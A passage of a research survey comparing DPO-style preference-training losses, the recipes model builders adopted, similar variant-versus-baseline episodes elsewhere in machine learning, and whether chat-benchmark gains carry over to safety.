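Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied the X accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share new machine learning papers with large audiences. The accounts posted half of these papers within a day of release. The team paired each shared paper with one that the account had not shared, matching them on year, venue, open access, number of authors, topic, and the citation counts and h-indexes (a measure of publication record) of the first author and the most prominent author.

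| Account | Matched papers | Median citations, shared | Median citations, not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

The shared papers had 1.7 and 2.6 times as many citations as unshared papers (the abstract rounds this to "2-3 times"). Some of that difference could be because the accounts pick better papers. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores for the 939 pairs that had them and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. They then used the scores to adjust for qualities they could not measure, such as novelty. Before this adjustment, sharing appeared to raise a paper's chance of ranking in the top half for citations by 19 percentage points. The adjusted estimates were smaller but still clearly above zero.

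This is suggestive, but review scores don't capture everything that attracts citations. These accounts could be more likely to share a paper from a famous lab or one with useful code, and such a paper could also be more likely to collect citations without being shared. The team could not match papers by institution because its affiliation data were incomplete. The adjustment also assumes that sharing a paper doesn't affect its reviews, but reviewers may have seen the posts.

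Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2024) estimated that promotion on X brings a computer science conference paper about 44 extra citations over five years, compared with about 7 for a physics article. Their statistical adjustment is seriously weakened by controlling for the number of followers of the people who posted about each paper. That number is always zero for papers nobody posted about, so it almost perfectly separates promoted from unpromoted papers and leaves few comparable ones. The data also end with papers from 2017, long before DPO.

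Randomized experiments, in which accounts can't choose the better papers to post, have found much smaller effects. For *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch, Côté and colleagues posted about 110 randomly chosen papers and left 440 others from the same journals as controls. These 11 life scientists had an average of about 15,000 followers each. In the five journals with download data, the posted papers were downloaded 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the post. Three years later, the posted papers had 7% to 12% more citations, depending on the database, but the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller trial with 177 articles, *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, found that a single post had no significant effect on citations, website visits or downloads.

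These trials don't rule out a large effect in machine learning. A post by Branch and colleagues led to only 18 clicks on average, while the AI accounts reach far more people, and a machine learning paper can influence new experiments within weeks. Together, the studies support at most the claim that a prominent post gets a paper more readers at first and may lead to more citations in machine learning.

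Code may be a better guide to what researchers will take up. In *GitScholar*, Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026) linked 558,000 AI papers to the GitHub projects that mention them. They trained a model to predict which 1,000 papers from a given year would have the most citations a year after publication. Adding GitHub activity, such as the number of users who had bookmarked a project, improved the model's precision by up to 12 percentage points over using citations and author records alone. GitHub data was also more informative than a public sample of Twitter data. Better prediction does not show that releasing code causes citations.

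Citations are a poor measure of belief. A paper on a new variant cites earlier ones as baselines to beat, and a critic of SimPO has to cite SimPO. A method can therefore become one of the most cited in its area even if few people think it is the best choice.

### Fast, but hard to check

Informal channels were most clearly useful when the alternative was to wait. Sharma's experiment came only ten days after Ammanabrolu's criticism. Users got warnings about the tokenizer, corrections to IPO and working learning rates from project pages, release notes or slides. Much of this information was too minor for its own paper, but it could determine whether a training run succeeded.

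Access to private talk was uneven, however. Lambert could ask people at large companies how PPO performed, and SimPO's developers heard from researchers at Meta. A student without such contacts had to wait for someone who had them to publish what they heard. Attention was also uneven. Of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared, 65% also appeared on AK's account. Weissburg and colleagues found that both accounts leaned heavily toward authors at US institutions, though the extent is uncertain because many affiliations were missing from their data.

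The lack of detail was most harmful for comparisons between algorithms. A practitioner can try a suggested learning rate and see within hours whether it helps. But nobody outside the original conversations can check a claimed difference of "well more than 5%", because repeating the comparison would require the model, data, tests and settings for both algorithms.

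## Which variants did model builders adopt, and what does that show?

The choices of teams that build and release their own language models are another kind of evidence about the variants. These teams have little reason to favor a loss they did not invent, and a bad choice can spoil a model that took weeks or months to train. Most of the several teams that have published detailed recipes kept DPO or stayed close to it, and their most common change to the loss was length normalization.

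### Tülu 3's comparison of losses

Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's successor to Tülu 2, builds on Llama 3.1. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained it in three main stages: SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. To choose a preference-training method, they trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback in 11 ways and averaged each resulting model's scores on their tests.

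| Method | Learning rate | Beta | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| PPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
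| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT model, so the team tuned it further and used it for the released models. But the team did six runs of it and only one of plain DPO. The best of the six scored 2.1 points higher than the plain DPO run, but it made one pass through the data instead of three. With the other settings unchanged, going from three passes to one raised length-normalized DPO's score by 3.9 points, so a one-pass run of plain DPO might have closed the gap.

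The betas also differ more than they seem to. Dividing a log-ratio by the response's length makes it much smaller, so beta has to be larger to have the same effect. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a new variant, multiplies the ordinary beta by the typical response length to convert between the two. Its ordinary beta of 0.05 becomes 13.6 for a dataset with a typical length of 272 tokens, and 18.2 for one with a typical length of 364.5.

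By the same rule, if responses have 300 tokens, Tülu 3's beta of 5 is equivalent to about 0.017 in plain DPO. That is a sixth of the beta in the DPO run, so the model can move much further from the reference. The largest value the team tried, 15, is equivalent to 0.05. The table therefore compares length-normalized DPO at low effective betas with plain DPO at a higher one. Mahadik and colleagues later found that a beta of 0.01 worked best for chat on the larger Qwen3 models, so plain DPO might also have done better with a lower beta.

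Both of the Tülu 3 team's SimPO runs used settings that SimPO's developers had suggested, and both left the model worse than SFT alone. This doesn't contradict the SimPO paper, which mostly reported chat scores, while Tülu 3's tests also cover knowledge, math and coding. The team moved on after these runs, though two runs at one learning rate are not enough to rule SimPO out.

Compute was one factor in the choice between DPO and PPO. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved PPO. They gained more by replacing UltraFeedback with their own mix of preference pairs, which raised the average score by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

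### SmolLM3 and LFM2

Hugging Face chose a different variant, APO, for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason at length first. The release post, *SmolLM3* (2025), says that APO was more stable than DPO and did better in "internal ablations", but gives no scores for that comparison.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide based on the project, describes how the team tried several losses. APO-Zero scored 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the SFT model on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Because the baseline is the SFT model, this gain mostly measures the value of preference training and is little evidence of APO's advantage over DPO. APO-Zero also had the best overall scores on tests less closely related to the training data. The team then used it for all further tuning, so they never gave the other losses the same attention.

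In the later experiments, learning rates around a tenth of the SFT rate worked well, and results were fairly stable from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs. A beta of 0.1 was best, and lower values left the model worse than SFT. Lower values let the model move further from the reference, but the guide states the reverse. Its results therefore suggest that letting the model move too far was harmful, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson it draws.

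In Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat tests, APO-Zero did worse than the pairwise losses at 8 billion parameters, but not clearly worse at 3 billion. So it may have been a good choice for a model of SmolLM3's size without being a better loss in general.

For LFM2, a family of small models, Liquid AI implemented a loss that includes both approaches. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) starts from a length-normalized reward, $s(y) = \beta h(y)/|y|$, and defines the loss for a pair as

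$$-\Big[\omega\, f\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - m\big) + \lambda\, g\big(\sigma(s(y_w)) - \sigma(s(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

The $\omega$ term compares the two responses directly, while the $\lambda$ term passes each through the logistic function first. Setting $\omega=1$, $\lambda=0$, $m=0$ and $f=\log\sigma$ gives length-normalized DPO, and setting $\omega=0$, $\lambda=1$ and $g(x)=x$ gives length-normalized APO-Zero. Builders can therefore tune the choice between named variants like any other setting.

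### Learning from the gap between weak answers

While the choice of loss was making little difference, a result about data changed what some builders worked on. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can learn from preference pairs even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as that response is better than the rejected one. The "delta" is the gap in quality between the two responses.

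In a toy experiment, DPO taught a model to favor more headings, and the model went far beyond the examples in its training pairs. The model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, normally wrote answers with an average of 5.9 bold section headings. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as imitation should. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO barely changed the average when both answers had three headings, and cut it to 1.1 when the preference was reversed.

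For a realistic test, the team used Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and prompts but replaced the preference pairs. A small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, with no judge rating the answers. The table gives averages over 11 tests.

| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu 3's score after DPO |
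|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | | 63.0 |

The best of the three weak datasets matched the original. Much larger models had written the original's responses, and GPT-4o had rated them at a cost of about $10,000. All these runs used DPO, yet results from the three weak datasets differed by up to 4.1 points.

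The small models were weak on average, but some were strong in particular subjects. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on MATH, twice the Tülu model's 31.2%, so some of the improvement in math may have come from better examples. GSM8K is a cleaner case because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2%, well below Tülu's 76.0%. Training on its answers still raised Tülu's score to 79.8%.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true answer, $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of those angles for the better and worse teacher. Training to prefer the better teacher's labels initially moves the student along the difference between the teachers' unit vectors, $u_c - u_r$, and

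$$\langle u_c - u_r,\; \theta^*\rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

If the two teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, the difference between them is 0.2 in the right direction, even for a student whose own cosine is 0.8. The teachers' errors also push the student sideways, but in high dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own errors. Training for too long still does harm because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors.

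Performance depends on more than the gap. The team made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Training on the two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models left Tülu worse than SFT alone did. In these runs, DPO lowered the probability of both responses, and the team suspects that it was teaching Tülu to avoid good answers.

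The method also worked with SimPO, so it doesn't depend on DPO's exact loss.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used the idea in its next major release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes DPO training for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. SmolLM3's developers had used the same two models for their reasoning data a few months earlier.

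For a development version with 7 billion parameters, further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This result supports the claim that contrast can help where imitation fails. It does not test whether a model can learn from weaker models, because the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, which scored 83.2.

The Olmo team also checked whether the gain survived the next stage of training:

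| Training of the 7B reasoning model | Average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 82.3 |

Including DPO raised the final model's average score by 2.2 points, though each score comes from a single run. DPO lowered the IFEval score, but RLVR more than made up the loss. A test of the model right after DPO would have shown a weakness that barely affected the final model.

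For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the team combined these pairs with others that a GPT model had rated. In their *Research in the Wild* slides, Geng and Lambert (2026) recall that the team fixed this second set by adding weak models to the pool and using the worst response as the rejected one. They also mention problems that the original research had not studied, including models that identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

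### Many recipes, few separate decisions

Many recipes copy earlier ones, so each recipe that uses a loss is not separate evidence for it. *OLMo* (2024) took its DPO settings from Tülu 2, which had taken them from Zephyr. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) changes the model architecture but reuses Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data unchanged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's behavior, follows Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages. These projects had good reasons to reuse a working recipe, but they did not independently find that DPO was best.

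Researchers can adopt a variant on another team's recommendation and still misdescribe how it works. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, uses length-normalized DPO because Tülu 3 recommended it, but also states that DPO's objective is "inherently length-normalized". Ordinary DPO's objective is not, which is why the software needed a separate option for the normalized version.

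Some of these projects also share researchers. Hamish Ivison worked on Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and delta learning, and the Allen Institute was involved in all three and in Olmo 3. Hugging Face and Liquid AI made their own choices, so their use of similar losses is more informative than another Allen Institute model would be.

Convenience also affects which methods builders adopt. Tülu 3's developers ran most of their preference experiments with DPO because iterating on PPO took more resources. Hugging Face left reinforcement learning out of SmolLM3 mostly for lack of time. When the company tried it after the release, the model's score on a competition math test, without extended reasoning, nearly doubled. SmolLM3's original recipe was therefore weak evidence of what would have worked best.

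### One stage in a longer pipeline

Research papers usually hold the SFT model fixed and compare losses, but model builders change both, and the two stages interact. Geng and Lambert say that SFT model A can score lower than SFT model B yet end up much better after DPO. They give no scores, but the pattern means that a team can't simply pick the best SFT model and then look for the best loss. Tülu 3's comparison used an early SFT model and UltraFeedback, while the final models used a different SFT model and different preference data.

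Later stages can also outweigh the differences that variant papers report. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8. That drop is larger than any lead over DPO in the original SimPO paper. The team accepted it in exchange for large gains elsewhere, including a rise from 23.3 to 57.9 on the AIME 2025 math competition. SmolLM3's developers blended several APO-trained models and then mixed in an earlier checkpoint to restore the model's ability to handle long texts, which it had lost during training. Its final scores reflect the whole process, so they don't show how much APO contributed.

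### Which changes lasted

Length normalization has the best record. Tülu 3's developers and Liquid AI both built it into their losses, and several of the controlled experiments described earlier also support it. *RainbowPO* found that it shortened the model's answers whatever the value of beta, while adding a margin brought no improvement. Builders took length normalization from SimPO but left out the rest of the method, and Tülu 3 kept the reference model that SimPO removes.

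Recipes from Hugging Face and the Allen Institute also use preference pairs with a deliberately large gap in quality. Fewer model builders adopted APO, which SmolLM3 used and LFM2's loss includes as an option.

None of these recipes uses IPO, KTO or ORPO as its main preference loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now lists ORPO's training code under "experimental", which is a weak sign of limited demand. KTO's absence may reflect the builders' circumstances more than the method's quality, since a team that can generate hundreds of thousands of preference pairs with open models has little need for a method that doesn't require them. A company with years of user ratings might value KTO more, but it would probably not publish its recipe. According to Lambert and colleagues, no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena had released that model's post-training data as of November 2024.

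## Has the same pattern appeared elsewhere in machine learning?

Several other areas of machine learning have gone through a similar cycle. Researchers proposed many variants of a successful method and reported large gains, but most of the gains were small or absent in later comparisons with better tuning. Some of these episodes predate DPO. In most of them, a few of the new methods held up.

### Image generators

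A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many new losses for training the pair, each with reported improvements. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven losses using nearly the same network architecture for each. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for every loss on each of four datasets, then retrained the best combination 50 times with different seeds.

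The table shows the average Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower is better.

| Loss | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN, from the original paper | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
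| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN. Li cites this result as a parallel to the finding that no variant significantly beat DPO. But the Wasserstein GAN had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, and with 50 runs each, only its lead on MNIST is small enough to be noise. Settings that worked well for it on one dataset did not carry over well to others, so a user with a small tuning budget might not have seen the benefit.

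The team recommended reporting the range of best scores to expect at each tuning budget. Five years later, *StudioGAN* (2022) still found practices that led to unfair evaluation. It also provided a library for building 30 existing GANs from shared components, which gave researchers better tools for comparing them fairly.

### Robots and random seeds

In deep reinforcement learning, the main problem was random variation between training runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the group averages (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, and some splits will show larger differences than others, so the p-value shouldn't be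 taken too literally. Still, if a paper had presented the two groups as a new method and its baseline, the difference could have passed for a real improvement.

Scores also depended on the code. With the same network and settings, three implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task. Anyone who used the weakest as a baseline could have reported a ninefold gain just by switching to the strongest. The ranking of algorithms also changed with the task. DDPG, another algorithm, scored about four times as high as TRPO on the running robot but only about half as high on a hopping one.

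Henderson and colleagues did not tune each algorithm fully, so their study cannot show which of the reported improvements were real. But it does show that the usual experiments were too noisy to determine this. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had their own study.

### Copied baselines in metric learning

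Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search. Many papers reported that their new losses more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low scores for the contrastive loss to a 2016 paper. That paper's code used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the baseline themselves. Most also chose their settings by accuracy on the test images.

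Musgrave and colleagues tested 12 newer methods against the contrastive loss and another early loss. They searched 50 settings for each, using separate validation images, and averaged ten final runs. The scores below are higher when a model ranks images of the same class first.

| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 26.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 46.9 |
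| SoftTriple | 2019 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 47.4 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 23.5 | 23.1 | 43.6 |

Musgrave and colleagues describe progress in metric learning since 2006 as roughly flat, which is slightly too harsh. CosFace, SoftTriple and two other methods matched the contrastive loss on the bird dataset and beat it by about 2 to 3 points on the other datasets, well beyond the error margins. Two of the four came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

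Even this check was not equally fair to every loss. FastAP performed about as well as the others on birds when the team raised the batch size from 32 to 256. The team also used a network learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every loss, which may have favored some of them. The team released its code so others could test new losses in the same way, but it isn't clear how much this affected later papers.

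### Faster optimizers

An optimizer turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for pretraining language models, and many papers claim their alternatives are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speed by how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, so an optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens when AdamW needs 13 billion has a speedup of 1.3.

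Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned every optimizer one setting at a time until no change helped, and repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, but seven of the ten had some advantage on models of up to about half a billion parameters. The best were Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion, which were typically about 1.3 times as fast. These four treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW properly in their own experiments, and their claim of a 1.4-times speedup was among the most accurate.

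The advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Muon averaged 66.98 on ten standard tests, against 67.15 for AdamW. An extrapolation to 7 billion parameters predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, nevertheless chose a version of Muon. Another team found that two other optimizers beat Muon, and Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to that team's smaller batches.

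In 2021, another group had already concluded that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. Wen and colleagues write that fair tuning is still the exception.

### Variants of LoRA

LoRA, the lightweight fine-tuning method that Li used for the largest model, also has many variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods with a thorough search of settings and concluded that "improper learning rates give a false sense of LoRA advancements". Some variants were slightly better in particular situations, but ordinary LoRA often matched or beat them.

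*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) helps explain why. On image classification, ordinary LoRA's average accuracy rose from 54.22% at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ to 90.75% at $5\times10^{-4}$. Several variants beat it at low rates, but their lead shrank as LoRA approached its best rate. One variant, LoRA+, trains half of the added weights at 16 times the nominal learning rate. When the nominal rate is low, LoRA+ may beat LoRA largely because this higher rate is closer to LoRA's best rate.

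### GRPO and reasoning

From 2025 the most active area for new variants was reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) calls group relative policy optimization (GRPO) the de facto standard for this purpose. GRPO simplifies PPO by removing the value function. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a program scores them, often with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A response with reward $R_i$ then receives the advantage

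$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Small changes to this formula produce new methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes every named variant as GRPO with one or two parts changed. MC-GRPO, for example, uses the median reward instead of the mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that three of the best-known methods are closely related. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by $\sigma$, and DAPO drops groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. Both methods also include other changes.

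Suppose a model writes eight responses per prompt. With GRPO, a prompt it answers correctly once has 66% as much weight in training as one it answers correctly four times. With Dr. GRPO, it has 44% as much. The groups of responses that DAPO drops would have had no effect under GRPO either, so DAPO's benefit comes from replacing them with more informative groups.

DAPO replaces uninformative groups of responses, which takes extra time. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) describes training a model to rate image quality, where about 16% of GRPO's groups were uninformative. DAPO raised the average correlation with the correct ratings by less than 0.01 but took about 40% longer per pass through the data. The developers chose GRPO, which might have matched DAPO's correlation if given the same training time.

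### Reasoning gains under retest

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published reasoning models with the same software and hardware. The AIME 2024 math competition, a popular test, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On such small tests, changing the random seed used to generate answers produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the scores. Some papers had still reported results from a single attempt at each question.

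Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the smallest tests and three on the others. Seven of the models they tested had started from DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B and been trained with reinforcement learning to improve their accuracy. The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but Hochlehnert's team found no significant improvement when they retested it. The team found robust gains only for DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model.

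Their results suggest the same conclusion about a second model, FastCuRL. It beat the starting model on all six tests and averaged 52.9%, compared with 53.0% for DeepScaleR and 48.4% for the starting model. These figures compare whole training recipes, including the data, so they don't show which changes to the algorithm worked.

Supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by larger models held up better. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the Qwen model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

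Some of the inflated claims came from baseline scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developers or independent testers did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model. The official scores sometimes came from prompts with worked examples, which makes the comparison slightly uneven. But if a few examples in the prompt improve a model as much as training does, the training may mostly have taught it the answer format. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also links conflicting results in this area to how well the starting model already suits the task.

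*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticizes papers that give the trained model more attempts per question than the original model. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, even without further training.

Software bugs weakened other baselines. Several "mixed-policy" methods combine imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage, much as ORPO combines SFT and preference training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces their reported gains to two bugs that had weakened the ordinary two-stage baseline. One was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, which silently discarded part of each batch when its optimizer ran on the CPU to save memory. With both bugs fixed, the two-stage baseline beat all five mixed-policy methods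 on tasks like those in training. The DeepSpeed bug also affected TRL, which many DPO experiments used, but only in runs that kept the optimizer on the CPU.

Some recent papers are more careful. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) uses a preregistered experiment to compare GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Preregistration makes it harder to adjust the hypotheses to fit the results.

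*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), which proposes a new variant, includes results from several training seeds and, separately, several evaluation seeds. On all four math tests, the variant's average lead over the strongest baseline is larger than the standard deviation between training runs. Its inventors ran the comparison, so an independent test would still be useful.

### How many variants survive?

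Five of these checks allow a rough count of the methods that "hold up," meaning those with a clear advantage on some tests and no clear disadvantage on the others. For optimizers, an advantage on the smaller models is enough.

| Check | New methods | Held up | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN losses | 5 | 1 | 6% to 25% lower distance on three datasets |
| Metric learning | 12 | 4 | About 2 to 3 points on two of three datasets |
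| Optimizers | 10 | 7 | Up to 1.4 times as fast, less on larger models |
| Reasoning models from R1-Distill 1.5B | 7 | 2 | About 4.5 points on average |
| Mixed-policy reasoning methods | 5 | 0 | None |

Of the 39 methods, 14 held up, or about a third. Excluding the optimizers, about a quarter did. Several of these judgments were close, and the methods that held up often had much smaller advantages than their inventors had reported.

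These figures probably understate how often new methods work in machine learning as a whole, because researchers tend to run such checks where they already suspect a problem. The same caution applies to a count by McGreivy and Hakim, cited in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), which found weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain physics equations faster than standard methods. But checks usually cover well-known variants, and obscure ones may do worse, which could bias the figures in the other direction.

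### Why preference training is harder to check

The conditions behind these episodes also applied to DPO. A new loss or optimizer often takes only a few lines of code, researchers use the same few benchmarks, and inventors have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. In preference training, researchers also disagree about what they are trying to measure.

Optimizer researchers can compare loss on held-out text, which a program calculates exactly, and math answers are either right or wrong, apart from formatting problems. More runs and equal tuning can therefore settle most disputes in these areas. Exact scores can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues' simulated swimmer earned a respectable score by curling up and flailing, but a video was enough to reveal the problem.

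GANs are a closer parallel because no formula fully captures image quality. As Lucic and colleagues pointed out, a generator that only reproduced its training images would get a perfect score. Chat tests add a judge with its own biases, such as those about length and style, and people often disagree about which answer is better. Tuning every loss equally for AlpacaEval 2 would show which one scores highest on it, but a different judge could still rank another model higher.

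## Do gains on chat tests carry over to safety?

Papers on preference training often describe the winning model as "better aligned", which can mean at least three things. The model may write answers that people or judges prefer in ordinary chat. It may handle risky requests better, refusing to help build a bomb but still explaining how to kill a Python process. Or it may have the goals its developers intended, even in situations nobody has tested. Nearly all the evidence in the variant papers concerns the first meaning.

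A model can become less safe while improving in chat. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on 14 datasets and also measured its safety with two tests, one of toxic text and one that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful.

| Preference data | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 44.2 | 91.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 91.9 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 50.8 | 67.3 |
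| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 50.7 | 58.1 |

UltraFeedback produced the largest gain in instruction following and left safety unchanged. The Chatbot Arena votes produced nearly as large a gain, but safety fell by 24 to 34 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who voted tended to prefer more toxic answers. Safety stayed between 89.5 and 93.1 with the other 11 datasets.

The choice of algorithm mattered less. PPO averaged 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety across five datasets, but the whole lead came from the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4. On the other four, PPO averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO.

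*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a smaller safety loss from DPO on Chatbot Arena preferences. It compares two versions of a model, one that finished pretraining on web text and one that finished on safety data. Over three seeds, DPO cut the refusal rate on harmful requests by an average of 9.1 points for the first version and 6.8 for the second. The drop ranged from under two points on one test to about 15 on another, so someone using a single refusal test could easily have missed it.

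### What the variant papers measured

None of the five best-known papers reported a refusal rate or a separate score for harmlessness in its main experiments.

| Method | Closest thing to a safety result |
|---|---|
| DPO | Trained on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, but asked the judge only which answer was more helpful |
| IPO | None, since the experiments used toy problems |
| KTO | Asked the judge to weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together in one win rate |
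| ORPO | Scored answers with a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data |
| SimPO | Reported accuracy on TruthfulQA |

A combined score can hide a loss of safety, because a model's win rate may still rise if it becomes more helpful but less careful. The comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues had the same limitation because it ranked methods by a single reward score.

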